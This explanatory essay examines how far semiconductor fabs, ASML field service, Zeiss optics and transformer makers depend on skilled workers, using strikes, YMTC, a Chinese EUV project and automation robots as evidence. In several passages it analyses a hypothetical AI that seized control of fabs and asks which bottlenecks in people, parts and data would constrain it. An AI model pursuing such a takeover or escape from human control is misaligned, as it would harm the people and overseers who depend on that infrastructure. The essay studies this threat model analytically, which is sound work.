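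A Lam manager told Oitzman that a job takes up to 30 minutes, including docking, and that doing it by hand typically takes two to four times as long. One Dextro can serve up to 100 chambers of Lam's Flex type once a month. At those limits, the robot would work 50 hours a month on jobs that would take 100 to 200 hours by hand. Someone would still have to operate it for those 50 hours, so each robot would save a fab between a third of a full-time job and a whole one. That is a small saving in labor, so if the robot pays for itself, it is probably through higher yield and shorter stoppages.

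At first, Dextro worked only with Lam's Flex G and H series, which etch insulating layers. Lam added three tool types in the June quarter of 2025, according to an *Earnings call transcript* from that summer. Dextro worked with six tool types by the end of 2025 and eight in the March quarter of 2026. Lam also introduced a smaller Dextro with ten times the computing power. Lam's chief executive said that customers had seen higher output and, in some cases, better yield.

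Counting tool types is a poor way to measure how much maintenance the robot does. Lam has more than 100,000 chambers installed worldwide, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. If Dextro fitted every chamber and each needed a monthly visit, servicing them all at the quoted rate would take about 1,000 robots. Even then, Dextro would perform only a few scheduled tasks on one company's machines. None of its three launch tasks involves diagnosing a breakdown.

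### How close chipmakers are to a fab without staff

A vice president at Samsung called Dextro a milestone in the company's "journey to the autonomous fab". Lam used the same expression in mid-2025, when it told investors it was at the forefront of realizing this "vision". Both were describing a goal, and such a fab might still employ people to supervise and repair it.

Chipmakers' actions are better evidence of whether fabs still need people than their slogans are. TSMC's number of technicians grew slightly in 2025, and SK hynix still staffs its fabs around the clock. In May 2026, facing an 18-day strike, Samsung asked a court to order that staffing and operations stay at normal levels. It would have had less reason to do so if it had believed its fabs could run that long without people.

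### Does unwritten knowledge decide yield?

Machines may be able to learn the handwork one task at a time, but some writers think the main obstacle is knowledge nobody has recorded. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that an AI that seized control by force would lose this knowledge, because engineers could stop sharing it. AI will therefore depend on human cooperation for at least a decade, dnhkng argues.

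The essay's main evidence is a comparison between Samsung and TSMC. Both buy the same lithography machines from ASML and, according to dnhkng, have comparable research budgets. Yet for 5-nanometer chips, the essay puts TSMC's yield at 80 to 90% or more and Samsung's below 50%. For 3-nanometer chips in 2025, it gives 90% or more for TSMC and about 50% for Samsung. The essay attributes the gap to decades of accumulated experience, such as a shift crew's knowledge that one tool runs slightly hot and needs a setting adjusted to compensate.

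These figures deserve little trust because chipmakers treat yields as trade secrets, and most public numbers come from leaks and analysts' guesses. A yield percentage also means little without the size of the chip. By the formula above, a process that yields 90% on a 1 cm² chip would yield only 50% on a 6.6 cm² chip. Two companies with equally clean fabs could therefore report very different yields because their customers ordered chips of different sizes.

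Transistor design may also explain the gap. For its 3-nanometer chips, Samsung switched to a new transistor in which the gate, the part that turns the current on and off, surrounds the channel on all sides. TSMC kept its older fin-shaped transistor for that generation and switched only in the next, so Samsung had to learn new steps while TSMC refined familiar ones. The design change can't explain a gap at 5 nanometers, where both companies used fins, but production volume might. TSMC makes far more of these chips for outside customers, which gives its engineers more chances to find sources of defects.

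Even a real gap between equally large chips would not show that the knowledge is unwritten. TSMC guards its recipes, so Samsung would lack them even if TSMC had recorded every setting in a database. The difference would matter for an AI with access to TSMC's computers, because it could read secret records but not knowledge that nobody had written down.

Fabs do write a lot down. Farah, writing for Applied Materials, another large tool maker, describes a database of "best-known methods" for setting up and maintaining its machines, gathered over many years. Siem's crew logs its repairs and observations. If a shift changes a setting to compensate for a tool that runs hot, the tool normally records the new value, and software could find the pattern without anyone explaining it. It is harder when an engineer senses that something is wrong with a run but can't say why, or when a technician goes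 by feel.

Training times suggest that written instructions are not enough. New technicians at Polar work with a trainer for three to six months to qualify on their first system. Siem says that even graduates who have studied the industry have to learn its tools on the job. According to dnhkng, TSMC gave the American engineers for its Arizona fab 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan. But some of that time goes into practice, safety and learning a large body of written procedure, so the length of training doesn't measure how much of the knowledge is unwritten.

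Arizona is the better test, because TSMC moved a known process to a new place with many new people. In January 2025 TSMC's chief executive told investors that the first fab there had begun volume production with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. He gave no figure, and TSMC had brought experienced staff over from Taiwan, so the result doesn't show what the American trainees could have achieved alone. It does suggest that whatever skills yield depends on aren't tied to one place, and that people who have them can pass them on elsewhere within a few years if they are willing to teach. It doesn't show whether an AI could acquire the same knowledge from records and sensors after the teachers had gone, and no chipmaker has a reason to run that experiment.

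Unwritten knowledge plausibly affects yield, but the gap between Samsung and TSMC is weak evidence that it does. If a fab lost all its experienced staff at once, its yields would probably be poor for a long time. How long would depend on how much of their knowledge an AI could reconstruct from the fab's data.

### What strikes show

Strikes are the closest thing to an experiment on how a chip factory runs without its workers. When Samsung workers went on strike in July 2024, the company said production was not disrupted. But the strike drew about 6,000 people, according to AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026). Even if all of them had worked in chips, that would be less than a tenth of the chip division's current staff in Korea.

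The strike that Samsung's union planned for May 2026 was far larger. The union's lawyer expected about 50,500 people, equal to nearly two-thirds of the chip division's Korean staff, to stay off work for 18 days. Tom Hsu, an analyst at the research firm TrendForce, told AFP that he expected memory production to stay at full capacity because the fabs were highly automated. But Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike threatening global supply* (2026) cites media reports that some customers might refuse shipments during a strike because they could not be sure of the chips' quality.

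The walkout would have been less complete than it appears from the union's numbers. A court had ordered the union to keep safety work and work that prevents damage to products at normal levels, and to make sure that materials did not degrade. The workers who do those jobs, who matter most in judging how much a chip factory depends on its staff, would therefore have stayed at work. Each of the two main unions faced fines of 100 million won ($72,000) a day for disobeying the order.

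Samsung had a wage deal by 4 June, before the 18 days would have run out. The deal gave chip workers bonuses up to 100 times larger than those of smartphone staff, and roughly 18,000 members left the union over it, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Fan (2026) writes in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* that this could further fragment future labor talks.

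Even a complete 18-day walkout would show little about the longer-term effects of going without technicians. If 100 chambers each needed a certain job once a month, with the due dates spread evenly, about 60 would be overdue after 18 days, by nine days on average. Many of those would still make good chips. After six months, every chamber would have missed the job about six times, and unplanned faults would have stopped many of them. Applied Materials warns that skipped maintenance leads to longer stoppages, and that worn robot bearings can vibrate unnoticed until they cause defects or break wafers. The company has an interest in giving this warning because it sells maintenance, but the damage it describes comes from ordinary wear.

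A short strike also leaves the stock of spare parts intact, and managers and engineers outside the union can deal with the worst faults. Everyone knows the technicians will return to clear the backlog. If output held steady for 18 days, that would show a fab can put off maintenance for that long.

### What would show that the job is automated

The decisive demonstration would be a fab that keeps its yield through a full maintenance cycle with no one going inside. The test would have to last longer than the longest interval between scheduled overhauls, probably a year or more. Machines would have to handle unplanned faults and scheduled cleaning in both the cleanroom and the subfab, and repair the ceiling vehicles and one another. The ban on entry would have to include the tool makers' engineers, whom fabs call when their own technicians are stuck. Remote operators would count as staff too,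 since a Dextro controlled by a technician still requires human labor.

This is a much higher standard than automating most of the work. Suppose a fab has 500 process tools, and each has an unplanned fault that needs hands-on work every 30 days, for a total of about 6,100 faults a year. If robots could fix 99% of them, someone would still have to go in about 61 times a year, or more than once a week. To cut this to one visit a year, the robots would have to fix all but one of the 6,100 faults.

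Long before that, fabs would probably start running night shifts without technicians and leaving failed tools unrepaired until morning. If chipmakers then extended the time without technicians from a night to a weekend, and then to a month, outsiders could track the progress through shift schedules and staff numbers without relying on the companies' claims about autonomy.

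## Installing and servicing lithography machines and other chipmaking tools

When a fab's own technicians are stuck, they call in the tool maker's field service engineers. These engineers matter most for EUV scanners, which are rare and complicated. The sales figures in ASML (2025) add up to 145 EUV scanners in the three years to the end of 2025, whereas more than 100,000 Lam chambers are in use. People who service EUV scanners therefore have few machines to learn on, as would a robot meant to replace them.

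Chipmakers paid ASML about €8.2 billion for service, parts and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. The figure for 2023 was €5.62 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

### What wears out in an EUV scanner

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner has to make its own light because no lamp or laser can produce the wavelength it prints with. A generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a near-vacuum, and a laser turns each droplet into plasma, which gives off a burst of EUV light. The latest commercial machines do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

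A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light. Other mirrors direct it to the mask, which carries the chip pattern, and then to the wafer. Nearly every material, including glass and air, absorbs this light, so the scanner uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light's path in a vacuum. Two moving platforms, called stages, carry the mask and the wafer and must stay synchronized to within a few nanometers while the scanner prints.

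| Part | What it does | What goes wrong | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | Shoots molten tin into the vacuum | The nozzle clogs or the tin runs low | Refill the tin or change the generator |
| Laser | Turns the droplets into plasma | Components wear and the beam drifts | Change modules and realign the beam |
| Collector | Gathers the light | Tin settles on it and the light weakens | Swap the mirror |
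| Stages | Move the mask and the wafer | Positions drift, or a sensor or cable fails | Measure, recalibrate, change modules |
| Vacuum system | Keeps air out of the light's path | Seals leak and pumps fail | Find the leak, change the part, pump down again |

How long these jobs take depends a good deal on the machine's design. A visitor to ASML described a new model around 2019 in a report published by EUV Litho, which organizes workshops on the technology. On earlier models, engineers had to take apart much of the scanner to change the collector, but the new one had doors that made it easier to reach. Users could also add tin as solid bars without letting air into the chamber. The droplet generator had been a major cause of downtime, and the visitor expected the changes to make the scanner available at least 90% of the time.

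Even at 90% availability, a scanner would be out of action for more than 36 days a year. ASML's current main model prints 220 wafers an hour, so it would miss about 190,000 exposures in that time. An advanced chip needs EUV light for many of its layers. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures (a round number for illustration), each scanner would lose the equivalent of about 9,600 finished wafers a year. A fab therefore has good reason to keep engineers nearby at night.

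### Unpacking, assembly and acceptance

ASML assembles most of its machines twice, first in its own cleanroom and again at the customer's site. In the cleanroom, it runs them under conditions that imitate that site. Once a machine meets the agreed specifications, or the customer accepts the remaining deviations, workers take it apart for shipping. ASML's most advanced EUV scanners are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

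Install engineers do the rest of the work at the fab. An ASML job advertisement on the job board refresh.cv describes their work as "from unloading to final system testing". They move the modules into the cleanroom, position them, and connect the power, cooling water, gases and vacuum lines. They then pump out the air and check for leaks. They start the light source, align the optics and stages, and print test wafers to measure how far the pattern is from its intended position. The site acceptance test then repeats the measurements made at the factory. Afterward, the fab's process engineers must qualify the scanner for their own products.

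According to press reports, installing each of the first machines in ASML's newest EUV series, the EXE, took about 250 engineers six months. That would be 125 person-years if every engineer worked the full six months, but the real amount must be smaller because different specialists come and go. Later machines in a series also usually take less work than the first. ASML sold only four EXE scanners in 2025.

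ASML's *Customer support* describes a service for moving machines that provides rented tooling and materials, along with install engineers who follow standard sequences. A chipmaker doing this job alone would need the special equipment and the procedures as well as the people.

ASML's accounting suggests that others could conceivably install its established models. The company counts installation as a separate service only if the customer or a third party could do it. For a new type of machine, it generally waits to record the sale until the machine has passed its test at the customer's site. ASML says that it has never failed to complete an installation. But the rule is an accounting test, and it falls well short of showing that a chipmaker could install an EUV scanner without help.

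### Who deals with a fault

ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance* says that its frontline support engineers are each assigned to one customer's fab, while others travel the world to deal with stopped machines, installations and relocations. ASML also has more than 1,000 support employees at its headquarters in the Netherlands, according to its *Customer Support*, and some of them write procedures and develop new tools for their colleagues in the field.

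ASML's account of its strategy describes the work of Edison Alameda, an engineer who supports EUV scanners from Chandler, Arizona. At seven in the morning he reads the night team's report on the past twelve hours. He and the first-line engineers then decide which problems are most urgent and who has the skills for each. At eight he prepares to meet the customer and explain the team's plan. When a scanner is down, the first-line engineers work on it in the fab while Alameda studies its data remotely. He asks for more time on the machine only when the data justify it, because the scanner can't be used for production during testing.

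If the first-line team can't solve the problem, second-line engineers with deeper knowledge of one or more modules step in. Alameda specializes in positioning, which covers the stages and the table that holds the wafer. The local organization resolves about 95% of issues and turns to ASML's regional network for the rest.

A local team that resolves 95% of issues itself still needs outside help often. Suppose a fab has 20 scanners and each has one issue a week that needs an engineer. The team would need help with 52 of the 1,040 issues in a year, or one every week. These are probably the unusual faults, for which a specialist's experience of other fabs is most useful.

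The number of engineers needed per scanner depends as much on covering every shift as on the number of faults. For example, if those 20 scanners required ten engineers on hand at all hours (a hypothetical figure), the site would need 42 people on 40-hour weeks, or about two per scanner, not counting traveling specialists and headquarters staff. A fab with only one scanner would need far more than two people to cover the same range of skills at night.

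Newcomers to this work need more preparation than the fab technicians described earlier, many of whom learn on the job within a year. In its advertisement, ASML asks for a bachelor's degree in a field such as electrical or mechanical engineering and expects experienced staff to coach newer colleagues during their first jobs on site. ASML formally opened a technical training academy in Phoenix in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*.

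ASML's engineers pass some of their knowledge to the customer. ASML's *Field Service Engineer*, an advertisement for work on older lithography machines, lists teaching the fab's staff and helping them with routine malfunctions among the engineer's duties. How much a fab learns depends partly on its contract, since ASML sells labor or parts alone as well as full service. A fab that has bought only parts for years has presumably had to build up its own repair crew, and would be disrupted less if ASML's engineers left.

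Engineers also upgrade machines that already work. In 2025, ASML upgraded scanners in customers' fabs to process 220 wafers an hour, as many as newly shipped ones and 37% more than the previous model. To maintain only its existing chip supply, an AI would need the repairs but not these upgrades.

### What remote support and AI took over

When pandemic travel bans kept specialists at home in 2020, ASML had engineers in the fabs wear headsets with cameras so that colleagues in the Netherlands could see the machine and talk them through a job. Specialists could guide the work remotely, but trained people still had to do it on site.

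Where there weren't enough trained people locally, chipmakers flew them in. Samsung sent several hundred staff by charter flight to its memory fab in Xi'an, China, in the spring of 2020, while it was expanding the plant. Fabs that were already running generally kept going. They had local technicians and field engineers and a supply of parts, so the travel bans are weak evidence of how a fab would manage without engineers. They do suggest that remote advice is more useful for maintenance than for expansion, which needs many skilled workers at once.

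ASML now uses AI for part of what the remote specialist did. Its lithography systems produce a stream of data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, the devices that move or adjust parts. Software looks for signs that something is about to fail and helps to narrow down the cause when it does. Chatbots search the company's knowledge base, and ASML is developing AI agents to trace faults to their root cause. Another agent system updates more than 90,000 work instructions, which about 15,000 engineers use. (That number covers more than field service.)

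In its 90,000 instructions, ASML has written down a great deal about how to do its work, so an AI with access to them would not have to start from textbooks. Yet ASML says that newer and more complex machines such as EUV scanners "still rely heavily on human expertise", and that engineers check the AI's results against physical rules. ASML sells both the machines and the support, so it has some interest in making its engineers seem indispensable. But it has at least as much interest in advertising its AI, which makes its statement about human expertise more believable.

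ASML's hiring plans also suggest that AI is not close to replacing field engineers. The company announced in early 2026 that it would cut about 1,700 positions, mainly in management and support roles, but Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that customer support would continue to grow. If AI were close to replacing these engineers, ASML would probably need fewer of them per machine. Growth in the number of machines could hide a small reduction of that kind, but not a large one.

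### YMTC after the American engineers left

In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents, unless they had a license, from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. The rule covered flash memory with 128 or more layers of storage cells, which YMTC, a memory maker in Wuhan, was already producing. Within days, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, pulled their staff out of YMTC. They stopped repairing installed machines and setting up new ones. In December, the US government put YMTC on a trade blacklist, which also cut it off from American parts and tools. The research firm TrendForce warned that YMTC might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024.

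YMTC laid off staff and its expansion slowed, but it raised billions of dollars and turned to Chinese suppliers for parts and machines. Its most advanced flash memory had 232 layers at the end of 2022 and about 270 in early 2025. In September 2025 it set up a company for a third phase of its Wuhan site. American lawmakers still worried about YMTC in 2026. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a Senate bill from that April singled out the company for its role in developing advanced chips.

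A large fab can therefore survive for years after some of its most important tool makers have withdrawn their engineers. It is much harder to say what YMTC lost, because the company doesn't publish its yields, the availability of its tools or how many wafers it scraps. A product with more layers shows that its engineers made technical progress, but they might have spoiled many wafers and left many machines idle along the way. YMTC might also have grown much faster without the withdrawal.

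The withdrawal was also far from complete. YMTC kept its own technicians, who had worked beside the American companies' engineers since the fab opened. It had spare parts in stock and could look for more on the secondhand market. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but its other engineers could continue. Flash memory doesn't require EUV scanners. YMTC kept some access to help with lithography, where Chinese companies had little to offer, and lost the American companies' help mainly with etching, deposition and inspection, where Chinese companies already had competing products.

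YMTC was able to replace both the parts and the engineers, but this took the labor of a whole national industry, which an AI without people would not have had.

### Servicing ASML's machines in China

ASML has never sold an EUV scanner in China, so the dispute over servicing concerns DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light with a longer wavelength than EUV. Chinese fabs can make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times. More than 300 of the advanced DUV machines are thought to be running in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

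ASML can still service these machines, with some limits. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said in April 2024 that it could service even the restricted machines as long as it used no American content, and that this condition applied to only a limited number of systems. The Netherlands requires export licenses for certain DUV models.

The MATCH Act, which Republicans and Democrats introduced in April 2026, would go much further. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American restrictions, extendable by up to 90 more. If negotiations failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to require licenses for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese facilities, and would normally refuse them. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that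 the Dutch government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. In late November 2026, a spokeswoman for one of the sponsors still expected Congress to include the measure in its annual defense bill.

Both sides assume that withdrawing the engineers would hurt, but there is little good evidence of how quickly. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would worsen within 12 to 18 months. It gives no source or method, so the estimate is no better than a guess, though it is plausible for a fab with good local staff and a store of parts. The article also reports that a full servicing ban could cost ASML 14 to 15% of its revenue. That is hard to reconcile with IO+'s statement a month earlier that the service revenue at stake is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or roughly 3 to 4%. The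 larger figure may include lost sales of new machines.

YMTC mostly lost help with other kinds of tools, so its experience doesn't show how well lithography machines would run without such help. ASML's records show that about 95% of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so lithography machines can last for decades. But those machines have had service, replacement parts and upgrades, and some have been refurbished and changed owners, so the records don't show how long they would last without that support.

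If Congress passed the ban, it would create the best experiment so far, though the results would be hard to interpret. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reports, and technicians can strip one machine for parts to repair the others. Critics of the bill warn that Chinese fabs might also take machines apart to copy them. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the fabs were repairing their machines or using them up.

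Chinese manufacturers could replace the machines only slowly. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) reports plans to build five domestic DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. At 20 a year, it would take 15 years to build 300. Production would presumably speed up, but the first Chinese machines may be slower and less reliable than the ones they replace.

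### The engineers who built a Chinese EUV machine

Tool makers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, but a secret government project in Shenzhen hired former engineers from one tool maker, ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that they had helped to build a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, completed early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

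Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Recruiters sought out recently retired engineers born in China, and the government's wider drive to hire chip experts from abroad paid signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Some recruits worked under false names. This strongly supports the view that engineers hold important knowledge about EUV machines that a rival can't get from patents and papers alone. It also shows that they can take that knowledge with them when they leave.

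The project also recovers knowledge without a teacher. Around 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV machines and reassemble them while a camera above each desk records the work. Those who succeed receive a bonus. This produces procedures worked out from the hardware itself, along with video of people carrying them out. Such recordings might also help an AI recover this knowledge without a teacher, although they can't show how much force a hand applies.

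The project has thousands of engineers and the support of a large state, but the engineers' skill has not made up for missing parts. According to the sources, the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to get optics like those of the German company Zeiss. They salvage components from old ASML machines, buy others through intermediaries and use export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

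Making light is also an early milestone. ASML released its first prototype EUV system in 2010 with a one-watt source. It took until 2018 to reach 250 watts, enough for volume production at 125 wafers an hour. ASML told Reuters that nearly two decades passed between its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and the first commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team should need less time because it knows that the technology works and which approach succeeded. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works for the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the machine was feasible and only the timeline was in doubt. He would call it meaningful progress if the light source had enough power, was reliable and didn't cause too much contamination. Keeping the source reliable and limiting contamination depend largely on maintenance.

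This account rests mainly on two anonymous people, and the project's secrecy makes their claims hard to check. They might overstate the importance of the ASML veterans, or know little about parts of the project that ran without them. Building a new machine also requires somewhat different skills from servicing an existing one. A service engineer starts with a scanner that worked until recently and a specification for every part, so servicing should be easier to learn than inventing a substitute.

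### The raid on the Georgia battery plant

In both Chinese cases, people and parts were in short supply at the same time. An episode outside the chip industry better isolates the effect of a shortage of people. On 4 September 2025, American immigration agents raided the construction site of a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained 475 people, including more than 300 South Koreans, many of whom had come to install and start up production machines. Most of the South Koreans flew home a week later.

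Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected a delay of at least two to three months, although the machines, parts, drawings and software all stayed in Georgia. Thousands of construction workers also remained in the region, and the companies could still phone their specialists in Korea. Before the flight left, President Trump had raised the idea of letting the workers on it stay to train Americans.

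Of these cases, this is the clearest example of missing workers causing a delay. But the raid removed other workers as well as installers and halted work on the site, and Korean companies became wary of sending replacements until they knew which visas were safe. Muñoz's figure was also a forecast made within days of the raid, and some of the delay he expected may have reflected legal trouble rather than a lack of skilled workers.

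If losing the installers could hold up a battery plant for months, losing them halfway through an EUV installation would probably be worse, because battery machines are simpler than EUV scanners and several companies make them. A finished plant would have been in a better position, because its own operators would have learned the machines during the start-up. A plant depends most on the maker's engineers between a machine's delivery and the time it starts working.

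### The engineer, the part or the maker's data

Which of the three is scarcest depends on how long the maker has been gone. In the first days, engineers are scarcest. Even with a spare module on hand, a stopped scanner can't run again until someone can fit and align the module, and the Georgia plant shows that drawings and telephone support don't quickly make up for a missing engineer. Over time, though, engineers can train others, change employers or work out lost procedures. YMTC found or trained enough people to keep going, and the Shenzhen project hired people with the experience it needed.

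After months or years, parts become a tighter limit than skilled labor. Without a replacement collector mirror, even a good engineer can do little more than take one from another scanner. In a hypothetical fab with 20 scanners that each need one new collector a year, 10 spares would last six months. Stripping some scanners for parts would then keep the others running for a while, but the number of working scanners would keep falling, however skilled the engineers. YMTC could find substitutes for etchers and similar tools, but even a national program with former ASML staff has had great difficulty with EUV optics.

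The effect of losing the maker's data is the hardest to judge, because none of the cases involved losing it alone. A fab has the fault history of its own scanners, whereas ASML can compare machines around the world. Losing that comparison would make rare faults slower to diagnose, and losing software support could matter more on machines that rely on constant automatic correction. Lost documentation can sometimes be recovered, as ASML itself has had to do for its PAS 5500, a lithography machine from the early 1990s. Nearly all of these machines are still in use, but the engineers who knew them are retiring and suppliers have stopped supporting some of the electronics. ASML is also reverse-engineering components and redesigning circuits to keep the machines running until at least 2035.

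The PAS 5500 shows that a company's archive can be an incomplete record of what its people know. ASML could still reconstruct what it had forgotten because it had working machines, skilled people to study them and factories to build the new parts. An AI that took over a fab along with ASML's files would start with more data than the team in Shenzhen had, but it would immediately be short of people to do the physical work, and soon short of parts. The parts shortage would last longer because each part comes from another workshop that relies on its own skilled people.

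## The suppliers of optics, materials and electrical equipment

A scanner that needs a new collector mirror stays idle however many engineers are waiting to fit one. Much of the chain works this way. When a product needs several inputs in fixed proportions, output depends only on the scarcest of them:

Q = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

Here xᵢ is the available amount of input i, and aᵢ is the amount needed for each unit of output. A small workforce early in the supply chain can therefore matter more than a large one near the end, if nobody else can supply what the small workforce makes.

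Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes the optics for ASML's scanners, had 9,349 full-time equivalents in 2025, according to Zeiss. That is about 0.4% of the 2.3 million data-center staff in Uptime Institute's forecast. If everyone at Zeiss SMT quit, ASML could finish only the scanners for which it already had optics, whereas employers who lost as many data-center workers could look for replacements in a large pool. The effect of losing Zeiss's staff would be slow, however, because scanners already in fabs would keep printing until they needed a part that only Zeiss makes.

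ASML says that many of its parts come from a single company or a very small number, though many of its 5,100 suppliers are probably replaceable. EUV parts are so specialized that paying for a second source often makes no economic sense. Two mirror makers would each need the same expensive machines, but each would get only half the orders and therefore half the practice. ASML's stated principle is "single sourcing, dual competence", which suggests that it wants someone besides the usual supplier to know how to make a part. It has no such fallback for optics. ASML says that it would in effect be out of business if Zeiss SMT stopped production for a prolonged period.

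### Zeiss's mirrors

According to Zeiss slides that EUV Litho published in 2022, Zeiss grinds a mirror roughly to shape, polishes it, corrects it with an ion beam and coats it. The ion beam, a stream of charged atoms, knocks material off the high spots. Technicians measure the surface between passes, and the mirror goes back for more work until it is good enough. If a finished mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be about a tenth of a millimeter high.

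No one could do this by hand, and slides by Reimann (2023) show that computers control the polishing. People set up the machines, interpret the measurements and decide what to do next. They also mount the mirrors in their frames and align them to within a thousandth of a millimeter, manually or with a robot's help. Zeiss says that at atomic precision, decisions often still depend on its specialists' experience. It employs more than 2,700 people in production at Oberkochen, its main site in southern Germany, though that figure is undated and may be several years old.

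Many of these specialists trained as precision opticians, which in Germany takes a three-and-a-half-year apprenticeship. At Zeiss, apprentices polish lenses and mirrors by hand before they move on to the machines. *Feinoptiker/Feinoptikerin* (Mayer, Emer and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the apprenticeship, says that manual steps remain indispensable despite growing automation. It adds that skilled staff are getting harder to find, and that many firms have made do with people from other trades who only partly meet the requirements. The guide covers the whole optical industry, including much simpler products, so it doesn't show how much handwork an EUV mirror needs.

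Zeiss put about ten million hours of work into developing the optics for ASML's newest series, the EXE, according to Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*. At 1,700 hours a year, that is nearly 6,000 person-years. Much of that work went into inventing things that a successor could copy, such as the vacuum chamber used to measure the mirrors, which has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tons. A successor would still have to build that chamber or keep the existing one working.

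Zeiss's optics limit how many scanners ASML can make. *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that ASML plans to raise output of its main EUV series by about 30% in 2027, from roughly 65 machines in 2026. Zeiss is adding 25,000 square meters at Oberkochen, but the first new building contains offices and opened in July 2026, four years after the groundbreaking, according to Zeiss SMT (2026). Tom's Hardware points out that more floor space doesn't shorten the months it takes to make a mirror. More space can still raise output, because a plant with room for twice as many mirrors at once can finish twice as many a year.

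An apprentice who started in September 2026 would qualify in early 2030, too late for ASML's 2027 target. The extra optics will have to come from current staff, recruits with other training, or better use of the machines. If ASML meets the target, the number of fully trained opticians can't have been a hard limit on output. ASML had €1.91 billion in loans outstanding to Zeiss SMT at the end of 2025, which suggests it sees capital as a large part of the problem. But it also says its suppliers struggle to attract and keep qualified people, so labor may well become the limit if growth continues.

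### Quartz and photoresist

High-purity quartz depends less on rare skills. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine nearly all of it at Spruce Pine. Crushing, washing and chemically treating rock are routine in mineral processing, and machines do most of the work under an operator's supervision. The companies keep their purification recipes secret, but competitors mainly lack the deposit. An AI that took over the mine would have the rock and perhaps the recipes, but it would still need people for blasting, hauling and repairs, as at any other mine.

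Hurricane Helene stopped work at both companies in late September 2024. They restarted within weeks, and chipmakers kept working. The interruption was too short to test the American Ceramic Society's claim that advanced chip production would halt within months, but it showed that buyers had some stock. Quartz keeps indefinitely, so anyone who expected to lose the miners could store years' worth.

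Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats the wafer before each exposure, is harder to store and usually keeps for months rather than years. A few mostly Japanese companies, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, make the most advanced kinds. Automated equipment mixes the resist. The skilled work is formulating it, keeping it extremely pure and adjusting it to a particular chipmaker's process, which takes chemists repeated rounds of tests with the customer. A bad batch from a few chemists can spoil the work of far more technicians. In early 2019 a supplier delivered TSMC a batch with one wrongly treated ingredient, which caused an unwanted polymer to form in the resist and ruin wafers. TSMC estimated that this reduced its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million.

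### Large power transformers

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and then enter a building safely. The largest weigh hundreds of tons. They contain coils of insulated copper around a core of special steel. At a factory in Roanoke, Virginia, computer-directed machines cut the core steel, but assemblers wound the copper, placed spacers between the wires and tied the sections together by hand, according to E&E News' *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid*. A badly placed spacer can leave the coil too weak to withstand a surge of current.

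That account dates from about 2022, but the work seems to have changed little. Energy Central's *The Factory Workers Who Build the Power Grid by Hand*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes "winders" at Hitachi Energy's Virginia plant who coil miles of paper-wrapped copper for one transformer. A unit takes four to six weeks, and winders need three to five years to master the job. The trade is spread across many companies and countries, so no firm has the position that Zeiss has in optics. The United States imports 80% of the large transformers it needs.

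Before the pandemic, buyers waited 30 to 60 weeks for a large transformer, according to the trade magazine POWER. At the end of 2023 they waited 120 to 130 weeks. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and at 144 weeks for transformers that connect power plants to the grid. By May 2026, buyers waited up to four years for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

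The queue for transformers grew because demand rose. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand increased by 116% for substation transformers and by 274% for those at power plants. Energy Central blames the winders' slow handwork, but workers also wound coils by hand when transformers arrived within a year of being ordered. The six weeks of handwork make up less than 5% of a 128-week wait, and for most of the remaining time the order is waiting in the queue.

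Scarce labor matters more in explaining why manufacturers haven't caught up, though factory capacity holds them back for about as long. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), Hitachi Energy's head of transformers says that specialized factory equipment takes two to four years to arrive. A company can train winders while it waits for the machines, so the longer of the two delays counts:

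| Change | Delay from equipment | Delay from training | Time to full output |
|---|---|---|---|
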